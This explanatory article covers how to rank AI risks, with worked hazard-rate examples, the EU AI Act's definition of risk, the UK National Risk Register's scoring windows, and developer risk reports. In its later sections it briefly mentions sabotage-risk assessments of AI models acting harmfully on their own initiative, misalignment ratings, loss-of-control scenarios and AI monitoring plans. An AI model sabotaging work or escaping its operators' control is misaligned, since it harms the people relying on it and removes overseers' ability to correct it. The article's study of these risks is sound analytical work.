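# How to rank AI risks: present risk or risk summed over time, and probability or probability times magnitude

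## What is being ranked, and why can four measures give four different answers?

Ranking AI risks means ordering the harms that AI could cause, usually so that a government, company or funder can decide which to deal with first. These harms vary widely: a chatbot gives a patient bad medical advice, a criminal group uses a language model to break into a hospital's network, or a system far more capable than today's escapes its operators' control and a great many people die. Some of these harms are already common and others have never occurred, but a ranking has to place them all on one scale. That scale depends on two choices that people often make without noticing: whether to count present risk or risk summed over time, and whether to use probability alone or probability times magnitude.

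Ranking AI risks involves two choices. An assessor can measure each risk as it stands today, over a short window such as the coming year, or add it up over a longer period such as thirty years. The assessor can also rank the risks by likelihood alone or by likelihood multiplied by the amount of harm. Together these choices give four measures, and the same risks can rank in a different order under each. All four are valid, but if a table labels its measure only as "risk", readers can't tell which one it uses.

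Rankings of AI risks differ partly because the word "risk" has several technical meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) separates them, and two are quantities that people rank by. The older is the probability of an unwanted event, as when a doctor puts the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life at about 50%. The newer is probability multiplied by severity, which entered risk analysis with WASH-1400, a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Writing about AI uses both. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) illustrates the newer sense with a medical chatbot that has a 1% chance of giving wrong advice. Multiplying that chance by an average liability claim of $500,000 gives a risk of $5,000 per consultation. In the older sense, the same chatbot's risk is 1%, and the two figures don't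 conflict.

### What a risk register contains

A risk register is a table that lists risks and scores each one, usually for likelihood and impact. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a typical template. Each row has a description of the risk, its category, estimates of its likelihood and impact, an "exposure rating" that combines the two, a planned response and its cost, the name of whoever is responsible, and a priority. The description has to be specific enough to score, such as a storm surge that floods the data center, ruins the file servers and stops the business from earning. "I'm worried about floods" is too vague, and by the same standard so is "misuse of AI".

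The priority column is the ranking. Quinn and colleagues fill it mainly from exposure, which is the total loss if the event occurs times the probability that it occurs, though they allow other considerations, such as stakeholders' concerns, to move a row up or down. Their template therefore ranks mainly by probability times magnitude. They do not specify a time frame, though they describe the register as a picture of a single point in time and ask organizations to use a consistent time frame when estimating the likelihood of each risk.

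The rows of a risk register need to use the same time period. A chance per year can't be compared with a chance over the life of a product, however carefully each is estimated. Even official definitions of a register treat time differently. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Register* includes one definition of it as a central record of "current risks" and another as a repository of what an organization understands about risks "over time".

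### Probability, magnitude and horizon

A probability in a risk register is the chance that a stated event happens within a stated period, and the number means nothing without both. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the chance of any single interaction with an AI system causing harm is usually low, but the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it builds up across users and over time. As an invented example, suppose one conversation in a million with a chatbot does serious harm, and the chatbot holds a million conversations a day. The probability of serious harm is then 0.0001% per conversation, about 63% per day and practically 100% per year.

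Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies will take advantage of this, a practice they call "risk hacking". A provider who wants a low rating can choose the event that yields a low number, or collect very little data, observe no harm in it, and report a probability of zero. An honest assessor faces a similar problem with events that have never happened, such as the use of an AI system to create a biological weapon. Since there are no past cases to count, the probability in the register is somebody's judgment. That judgment can still be useful, but a 5% based on decades of accident data and a 5% based on a discussion among experts look identical in the table.

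Magnitude is the amount of harm done if the event happens, in stated units such as deaths or dollars. Ranking by magnitude requires one unit for every risk, which is awkward for AI. Gasiola and colleagues point out that money is a suitable unit for property damage but a poor one for harm to free expression or democracy. Courts do sometimes set a sum, as when an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad. But the Commission's own impact assessment for the EU AI Act concluded that effects on fundamental rights are hard to quantify, at least in money. A cruder option is to grade severity as low, medium or high. These grades are enough to sort risks by severity, but they can't properly be multiplied by a probability.

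The horizon is the length of future time that an assessment covers, and it has two parts. In *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, Logan, Aven and colleagues separate the period during which the analyst watches for events from the period after each event during which the analyst counts its consequences. Their example is Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. One month after the storm, there had been 534 excess deaths (deaths above the level of previous years). After six months there had been 1,654, because the long disruption also killed people. An analyst who stops counting after one month therefore gives the storm about a third of the magnitude that a six-month count would give. Logan and colleagues also compute the expected deaths from similar hurricanes in the Caribbean, and the result rises when they lengthen either period.

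Similarly, an assessor of AI risk who considers only events in the coming year still needs a rule for counting deaths those events cause in year three. The simplest convention is to define the "horizon" as the period in which an event must occur to be counted, and to include in its magnitude all the harm it eventually causes.

### From a yearly rate to a probability over many years

Longer horizons require one more quantity, the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Engineers use it for parts that wear out. Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrical engineering, gives the exact definition for a part that cannot be repaired: the probability that the part fails in a short interval, given that it has survived to the start of that interval, divided by the interval's length, as that length shrinks toward zero. The hazard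 rate is also called the "force of mortality". Because it is a rate and not a probability, it has units such as "per year" and can be larger than 1.

If the rate stays constant, the probability p that the event happens at least once in T years is

p = 1 − e^(−rate × T)

where e is the constant 2.718… The reasoning is short. Cut the T years into n small steps. The chance of getting through one step without the event is about 1 − rate × T/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number raised to the power n. As the steps get smaller, this approaches e^(−rate × T), which is the chance that the event never happens. Subtract it from 1 and what remains is the chance that it happens at least once.

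Suppose an event has a rate of 0.05 per year over thirty years. Multiplying the two gives 1.5, or 150%, which cannot be a probability. The formula gives 78%. This is lower because the event can happen more than once in the same future, for example in year four and again in year twenty, and the probability of "at least once" counts each future only once.

A 5% chance each year is not quite the same as a rate of 0.05 per year. The equivalent rate is −ln(1 − 0.05), or about 0.0513 per year, where ln is the natural logarithm. At that rate, the probability over thirty years is 79%. The yearly chance gives the same result without the rate, since the probability that the event happens at least once in thirty years is 1 − 0.95^30. The difference between the rate and the yearly chance hardly matters for rare events, but it is large for common ones. For example, a 90% chance each year corresponds to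 a rate of about 2.3 per year.

The conversion also requires a constant rate, as the tutorial *Rates & Probabilities* warns, and there is little reason to expect the rate to stay constant with AI.

### Expected harm and exceedance probability

Expected harm is the average harm over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It equals the sum of p × d over the outcomes, where p is the probability of an outcome and d is the damage it does. For a single outcome, this is probability times magnitude. TU Delft's engineering textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* points out that engineers usually state probability per year, so expected harm is measured in euros or deaths per year. Measuring harm per year is a choice about time that is easy to overlook.

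The same average can also describe very different risks. An expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year might mean 1,000 deaths every year, or a 5% chance each year of 20,000 deaths and otherwise none. TU Delft makes this point about single values in general, and recommends supplementing the average with a curve that shows, for each possible amount of harm, the chance that the actual harm is larger. This chance is called an exceedance probability. The nuclear industry began drawing these curves for deaths in the 1960s. Quinn and colleagues give a cybersecurity version, in which an imaginary organization has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

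AI risk modelers use both quantities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives, as an example of a useful result, the probability that a system will exceed a particular harm threshold within a defined time horizon. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims to estimate expected annual damage by breaking each scenario into how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. Both measures are attractive because a regulator can set a limit, such as $1 billion of damage a year, and compare the estimate with it.

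### The definition of risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and places heavier duties on the riskier ones, so its definition of risk matters. *Article 3(2)* defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is to occur and how severe it would be. It does not specify that the two should be multiplied, or the horizon over which to measure the probability. A probability of 5% could be per use, per year or over the whole time a system stays on the market.

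The wording predates the Act and matches the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) identifies as the root of many international product safety standards. The missing time horizon probably matters little for a toaster or an elevator, because the product's working life supplies a natural period. A natural period is harder to identify for an AI model that other companies build into their own products and that its developer keeps changing.

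An earlier draft from the European Parliament, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, came closer to including time. It had a further definition, for "significant risk", that included the "duration of its effects" along with severity, intensity and probability. Duration covers how long a harm lasts, but not how far ahead to look for one. The final Article 3 does not define "significant risk". It does define "systemic risk", a term used for the most capable general-purpose models, partly through effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", which points toward the future without specifying a number of years.

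Gasiola and colleagues consider several readings of the combination of probability and severity. One is expected harm. In another, which they call "severity-first", the regulator sets a threshold for severity and estimates probability only for the systems above it. A "probability-first" regulator would start with a threshold for probability. Which systems count as high-risk depends on the reading. They think the Act leans toward severity-first because it bans some practices without any calculation of how likely the harm is. Their example is the ban on police use of live facial recognition and similar tools in public places, which has exceptions. If they are right, someone who multiplies probability by severity and calls the product "risk as the Act defines it" is adding something that is not in the text and may not fit it very well.

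In practice, others choose their own measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company that multiplies likelihood by severity and then by "observability", meaning how hard the problem is to detect and predict, to get a score between 1 and 64. The evaluation objects that it is unclear how the company arrives at the scores it multiplies. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, more explicitly defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified time horizon. This definition uses probability times magnitude but leaves the choice about time open, since an assessor could specify a horizon of one year or thirty.

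### One register under all four measures

A small risk register, in which every number is invented, shows how the choice of measure can change the ranking. Risk A might be a faulty medical tool that kills people in most years, and risk B might be an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Risk C is a disaster that only a much more capable AI system could cause, so its probability is tiny for ten years and then jumps.

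| Risk (invented) | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | Yes, at most once a year |
| B | 5% | 20,000 | Yes, at most once a year |
| C | 0.001% for ten years, then 0.5% for twenty | 10 million | No |

The four measures give these results:

| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability this year | 90% | 5% | 0.001% | A, B, C |
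| Expected deaths this year | 90 | 1,000 | 100 | B, C, A |
| Probability over 30 years | near 100% | 79% | 9.5% | A, B, C |
| Expected deaths over 30 years | 2,700 | 30,000 | about 950,000 | C, B, A |

The chance that C doesn't happen in the first ten years is 0.99999^10, and the chance that it doesn't happen in the next twenty is 0.995^20. Multiplying these gives a 90.5% chance that C doesn't happen in thirty years, and so a 9.5% chance that it does. Since C can happen only once, its expected deaths are 9.5% times 10 million.

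Because A and B can recur, their expected deaths over thirty years are thirty times the yearly figure. Multiplying B's 79% by 20,000 gives about 15,700, roughly half the correct answer, because 79% is the chance that B happens at least once, while B happens one and a half times on average in thirty years. Using cumulative probabilities in a long-horizon register therefore understates the expected deaths from every risk that can recur.

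Each row of results is the answer to a different question: which event is most likely to happen this year, which will kill the most people this year on average, which is most likely to happen at some point in the next thirty years, and which will kill the most people on average over those thirty years. The answers to the first and last questions put the events in the register in exactly opposite orders, even though both are calculated correctly.

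The two probability rows give the same order. With constant rates they always would, because a higher constant rate gives a higher probability over any number of years. A longer horizon can change the order only if a rate changes over time, and C's rate does not rise enough to do so. If C's later chance were 10% a year instead of 0.5%, its thirty-year probability would be 88%, higher than B's. The four measures would then give four different orders: A, B, C for probability this year; B, C, A for expected deaths this year; A, C, B for probability over thirty years; and C, B, A for expected deaths over thirty years.

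Thresholds change the ranking again. An assessor who puts severity first and ignores any risk below 10,000 deaths excludes A, although A is the only one of the three that will almost certainly kill somebody this year. An assessor who puts probability first and ignores any risk below 1% a year excludes C, even though C could kill 10 million people. Exceedance probability also depends on the threshold. The chance of more than 10,000 deaths over the thirty years is 79% for B, 9.5% for C and zero for A. Only C could cause more than a million deaths in that time, because B would not reach that total even if it struck every year.

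C's first place in the bottom row depends on a guess about its chance after year ten, which nobody can check today. C would stay ahead of B even if that later chance were thirty times smaller, but not if the sum stopped at ten years. B would then lead with 10,000 expected deaths, against 1,000 for C and 900 for A. Over eleven years, C comes first with about 51,000.

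## What does a "current risk level" record in practice, and where does future risk go?

The UK's National Risk Register is one of the better examples of a current risk level in use, because the government explains how it scores risks. The method doesn't fit AI well, and the government deals with most AI risks elsewhere.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment. It is meant for people who prepare for emergencies in public services, businesses and charities. According to its companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, including floods, power cuts, pandemics and terrorist attacks. Each acute risk gets a likelihood score and an impact score, both from 1 to 5.

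### What officials score

Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for flooding or a pandemic, rather than the risk in general. This is the worst plausible version of the risk after setting aside highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. The river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

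The rule is meant to keep the assessment from comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others, according to an older description of the method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Each scenario has to be "challenging yet plausible" and draw on background information such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. This standard is much easier to meet for floods than for events that have never happened.

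A reasonable worst-case scenario is roughly one point on an exceedance curve. Multiplying its probability by its harm does not give the total expected harm from flooding, because this leaves out smaller, more frequent floods and anything worse than the plausible worst case. Leaving out the extremes may not matter much for river floods, but it matters a great deal for AI because the outcomes that some researchers worry about most, such as human extinction, are extremes. An official who considers extinction highly unlikely will exclude it before scoring, so its magnitude never enters the calculation.

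The likelihood score reflects the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a fixed window. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), written for an earlier edition that used the same windows, explains where the percentages come from. For accidents and natural hazards, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and turn the result into a percentage. The percentage then falls into one of five bands:

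| Likelihood score | Chance within the window |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | More than 25% |

The top band starts at 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely. An event that happens in most years, like the faulty medical tool in the invented register, would get the same score, 5, as an event with a 26% chance.

The five impact levels are minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Officials choose a level by scoring the scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, international relations, and changes in public behavior, including outrage. They consider the scope, scale and duration of the harm on each dimension, then combine the seven scores into one. This method doesn't require a single unit of harm, but somebody still has to decide how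 to combine the dimensions. Officials also focus on harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad, so a disaster that killed mostly people in other countries would score lower than its total death toll suggests.

The impact scale is logarithmic, like the likelihood scale, so that very large and fairly small disasters fit on one chart. But it stops at 5, so an attack that kills 20,000 people and a disaster that kills 10 million would presumably both count as catastrophic, although the second kills 500 times as many. A reader with only the scores can't recover that difference, which put risk C first in the invented register's thirty-year total.

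### Two windows on one axis

Officials use a five-year window for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and storms, and a two-year window for malicious risks, such as cyber attacks and terrorism, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Both kinds go on the same chart with the same five bands. The Cabinet Office gives "like-for-like comparison" as a reason for using one scale, and the UK government says in the 2026 guide that officials assess every risk in the same way.

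But a 10% chance over two years and a 10% chance over five years are different. To compare them, convert each to a chance per year. If the hazard rate is constant and the event has a chance P of happening at least once in T years, its chance in one year is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). For a 25% chance over five years, that is 1 − 0.75^(1/5), or 5.6%. For a 25% chance over two years, it is 1 − 0.75^(1/2), or 13.4%. The same calculation for every band gives the following:

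| Likelihood score | Chance per year if non-malicious | Chance per year if malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.04% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | More than 5.6% | More than 13.4% |

The 5–25% band corresponds to hazard rates of about 0.010 to 0.058 per year for a non-malicious risk and about 0.026 to 0.144 per year for a malicious one.

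An attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely in a given year as an accident at the same point in the same band. The upper end of each middle band is only five times its lower end, so a factor of two and a half is often enough to change a risk's score by one. For example, the 2026 register has a long-standing entry for accidental failure of water infrastructure and a new one for a cyber attack on it. Suppose each had a 2% chance per year. The accident would have a 9.6% chance over its five-year window and score 4, while the attack would have a 4.0% chance over its two-year window and score 3. A water company that used the scores to set its priorities would prepare for the accident first, even though the two are equally likely in any given year.

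Using a shorter window for attacks than for accidents makes deliberate misuse of AI look less likely, relative to accidents, than it would on a common timescale. The government has a sound reason for the shorter window, since nobody knows what a hostile group will want to do in four years' time, and a five-year figure for its attacks would be partly guesswork. Officials also doubt that attacks occur at a constant rate, which the conversion above assumes. But they could still assess storms and accidents over two years as well, or print a yearly chance beside each score.

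### Earlier windows and a probability floor

The UK government has used several other time windows. Its 2010 National Security Risk Assessment covered risks up to 20 years ahead. For the 2015 edition of the public register, the government asked experts about the next five years, for both hazards and malicious attacks. The security assessment later used a two-year window. Since the 2022 assessment, officials have used two years for malicious risks and five for the rest.

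These changes matter most for a risk that is small now and grows later. In the invented register, risk C's yearly chance jumps from 0.001% to 0.5% after ten years. Its probability is 4.9% over 20 years, which would score 3 on today's scale, but only 0.005% over five years and 0.002% over two, both of which score 1. Shortening the window from 20 years to two would therefore lower C's score from 3 to 1 without any change in the danger.

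Older versions of the method reportedly also had a floor, which excluded any scenario with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance, whatever its impact. This is the simplest form of the "probability-first" approach. It keeps the list short and stops officials from spending time on very unlikely events such as asteroid strikes, but it can also exclude risks with a high expected harm. A 1 in 100,000 chance of an event that kills 70 million people, about the population of the UK, amounts to 700 expected deaths, more than an event that is certain to kill 500. Which risks the floor excludes also depends on the time window. Risk C has exactly a 1 in 100,000 chance in its first year, so it would be at the floor if officials measured over one year and above it if they measured over two.

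### AI as a chronic risk

The scoring system applies only to acute risks, which the government defines as discrete, time-bound events that require a sudden emergency response. It defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and it includes AI among them, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The 2020 register included chronic risks, but the government removed them from the next edition after dropping them from the 2022 security assessment. It said it would set up a separate process for them.

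The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers 26 risks. It describes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" as less effective for systemic, enduring risks. Officials reviewed the literature, ran workshops about possible futures and mapped how the chronic and acute risks might affect one another. The document includes an exercise in which organizations pick several chronic risks, write a scenario that combines them, and trace its consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond.

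The four-page chapter on AI covers the most capable general models. It describes biased outputs, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks, child sexual abuse material and job losses. Under "short-term trajectories", it suggests that AI-generated disinformation could increase mistrust of government and that open models could help less sophisticated criminals. Under "longer-term uncertainties", it lists unemployment and an arms race between countries. A diagram connects AI to acute risks, including the use of advanced AI to design biological weapons. The chapter gives no likelihood or impact scores, and it doesn't discuss the possibility that people lose control of an AI system.

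There is a decent argument for leaving out the numbers, since "impacts from the use and capability of AI" isn't an event that either happens or doesn't, and a percentage for it would be close to meaningless. But without scores, a reader can't compare AI with anything in the register. Disease X is listed with a catastrophic impact and a 5–25% chance over five years, while AI has four pages of description and no scores. Someone dividing a budget between them could take the missing score as a sign that AI is less urgent, which the analysis neither supports nor contradicts.

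Part of AI's risk also enters the register through the scores for acute risks. Whenever officials update the register, the departments responsible for each acute risk have to provide evidence of how chronic risks such as AI affect it. If AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier, for example, the likelihood score for a cyber attack should rise. This covers AI's contribution to familiar emergencies over the next two or five years, but not disasters that only a future AI system could cause, because those have no acute entry.

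The division also assumes that AI would do harm gradually, which is how the government describes chronic risks. Some harms from AI probably will be gradual, but if a system escaped its operators' control and disabled a power grid, that would be a discrete event requiring an emergency response, which is the definition of an acute risk. The government shortened the window for malicious risks because they change quickly. AI changes at least as quickly, but ministers describe the document that covers it as a snapshot and plan to replace it at some point before the end of the current Parliament.

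In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis didn't say whether it would. He replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. He also pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The guide to the July edition of the national register describes several new entries, including a failure of digital systems and an attack on data infrastructure, but none for loss of control. So at least one part of the government registers loss of control as a risk, but the national register's guide doesn't show planners where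 it would rank beside a flood or a pandemic.

### Risk reports about models that exist

AI developers also have to choose between present and future risk. Several publish risk reports that assess their models' dangers and describe their precautions. The most literal example of a current risk level comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March. The report describes conditions during that month, so readers can learn little from it about April, whereas British officials use the UK register to estimate what could happen in the next few years.

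Conditions can change a good deal in a few months. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. The review also argues that Anthropic's reasoning about AI systems that do AI research missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A report can therefore be right that no current model can replace the researchers but overlook a large increase in how fast they work.

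A report can last longer if its conclusions carry over to later models. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that the same assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. This extends the conclusion without a forecast, because the old argument still works if the next model is similar enough. It doesn't work for models that are different enough to matter, and people most need an assessment of those models.

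Anthropic's next full report, in August 2026, covered February to July. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and rates none of four kinds of risk above "low". Two had gone up since February. Misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that no one at the company had noticed a gap in a safety filter for eleven months. Anthropic's view of its own current risk was therefore wrong for most of a year, which shows that looking only at the present doesn't guarantee accuracy.

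### Triggers based on expected models

A developer can also commit to act when it reaches some threshold. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for progress to double in speed, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. The second way also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend would likely bring even greater acceleration.

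The threshold measures how fast models improve, which is neither a probability nor an amount of harm. That speed matters to a ranking because it affects how long the other numbers stay valid. If models improve twice as fast, a report on the past six months goes out of date in about half the time.

The policy applies if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" the doubling. In the August report, the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed that part of the unredacted report and wrote on 5 November that it thought the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures, which is closer to 2 than most readers of the public version would have guessed. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant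 researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main figure, which is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so the data could not establish whether Anthropic was above the threshold even at present.

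In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had released a system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety, in which it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is going. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reached the same conclusion as the filing without relying on expectations. Based on her colleagues' assessment and the text of the policy, she thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

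The argument for including expectations is that a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research that produced it is over. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had happened before. A company that waits for clear evidence may therefore decide how carefully to build its next model only after it has built it.

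This leaves outsiders with less to check. Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Without a date, nobody can turn the expectation into a probability over a stated period or later show that it was wrong. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them from the public version of the assessment. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, describing this risk openly in a public risk register would make it somewhat worse, a problem that hardly arises with floods.

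The consequences of meeting the threshold are also partly undecided. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy describes plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems, and have outsiders review its risk reports.

Some decisions can only draw on expectations because the model doesn't exist yet. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January to improve its safety and security first. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or use one internally. A report on existing models could inform such an assessment but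 could not replace it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to requiring developers to forecast. It is voluntary, and developers of the most capable models can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign it must divide each systemic risk into tiers and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Anthropic's filing did not include such a date. The estimate covers when the model will arrive, but not how much harm it would do. For a risk like C, it would give the year in which the yearly chance jumps, but not how high it goes.

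### The case for a short window

Governments have good reason to favor short windows, because they can base a two-year estimate on current intelligence, known weaknesses and recent accidents. A thirty-year estimate also has to account for technologies not yet invented and governments not yet elected. AI is hard to forecast even five years ahead.

Reviewers can also check short-window estimates while the people who made them are still in their jobs, whereas checking a thirty-year register would take thirty years. One outcome can't prove a 10% estimate wrong, but outcomes across a whole register can show that its estimates are poor. If officials correctly place twenty risks in the 5–25% band, between one and five of the scenarios should occur within the window on average. If none occurs in several successive windows, the officials are probably too pessimistic, and if ten occur in one window,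 they are almost certainly too optimistic.

The strongest reason is that the UK register is meant for emergency planning. The government uses its scenarios to prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as injuries and the loss of essential services, and maintains national stockpiles and expert response teams for them. A planner deciding how many generators a hospital needs has to know what could cut the power before the next review. A danger that begins in year eleven can be left to a later edition. On this view, regular updates are enough to cover future risks, because each edition looks a few years further ahead than the last.

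Risk C shows how much warning a moving window gives. Suppose officials publish a new edition at the end of every year and, generously, that they know exactly when C's yearly chance will jump. With a five-year window, C scores 1 for likelihood until the end of year six, when the new edition first includes year eleven. C's probability then rises to about 0.5%, which scores 2, four years before the dangerous period begins. With a two-year window, C doesn't score 2 until the end of year nine, which leaves one year's warning. Even at the end of year ten, days before the jump, C's two-year probability is just under 1%, so it still scores only 2.

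For many emergencies, a year's warning is enough, because a government can buy generators or train hospital staff in that time. For some AI risks, the most useful precaution may be to delay training a model or to secure it before anyone can steal it, and both have to happen before the model is in use. A register with a two-year window would give enough warning only if noticing the problem, agreeing on a response and carrying it out takes less than two years.

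## How is risk added up over time?

A two-year window leaves out any danger that begins in year eleven. If an assessor lengthens the window to include that danger, the hazard rate changes within the window. The formula for a constant rate, 1 − e^(−rate × T), then no longer applies, but the general version only replaces rate × T with the integral of the rate over the window.

### The survival formula

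Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t, and S(t) the probability that the event has not happened by then. S starts at 1. In a short interval of length dt, a world that has avoided the event so far has a chance of about h(t)dt of suffering it, so

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)dt)

Subtract S(t) from both sides, divide by dt and let the interval shrink, and the result is

dS/dt = −h(t) × S(t)

Dividing both sides by S leaves the rate of change of ln S on the left and −h(t) on the right. The logarithm of S therefore falls by exactly the hazard that has accumulated. Since ln S starts at zero, integrating from 0 to t gives

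S(t) = exp(−∫ h(u) du), with u running from 0 to t

The cumulative hazard, H, is the integral of the hazard rate from today to time t, which is the area under the hazard rate's curve. The chance that the event happens at least once by time t, called the cumulative probability, is 1 − e^(−H).

Risk C in the invented register has a rate of about 0.00001 per year for ten years and 0.0050 per year for twenty. The area under the rate curve is 10 × 0.00001 + 20 × 0.0050, or about 0.100, so the probability that the risk occurs within the thirty years is 1 − e^(−0.100), or 9.5%. Multiplying the thirty yearly chances of survival and subtracting the product from 1 gave the same answer.

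People confuse cumulative hazard with cumulative probability partly because the two nearly coincide when they are small:

| Cumulative hazard | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), which presents an economic model of how fast to develop AI, distinguishes the probability of catastrophe from cumulative hazard. It converts a 75% probability into a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386.

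Other authors use similar words for both quantities. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use "cumulative risk" for the area under the hazard curve, which can be infinite. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of a catastrophe, and also calls it a cumulative level of risk. A "cumulative risk" of 0.5 means a 39% chance of catastrophe in the first usage and 50% in the second.

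Mistaking cumulative hazard for probability doesn't change how risks rank over the same period, because a larger cumulative hazard always means a larger probability, but it does change how much a precaution seems to be worth. Cutting the cumulative hazard by 0.5 raises the chance of survival from 37% to 61% if the hazard starts at 1, but only from 0.7% to 1.1% if it starts at 5.

### Constant rates over unlimited time

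An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of not happening in a century, and so a 63% chance of happening at least once. Over 500 years, that chance rises to 99.3%. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 9.5% over a century, 63% over 1,000 years and 99.3% over 5,000 years. At any constant rate above zero, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, and the probability that the event happens at least once approaches 100%.

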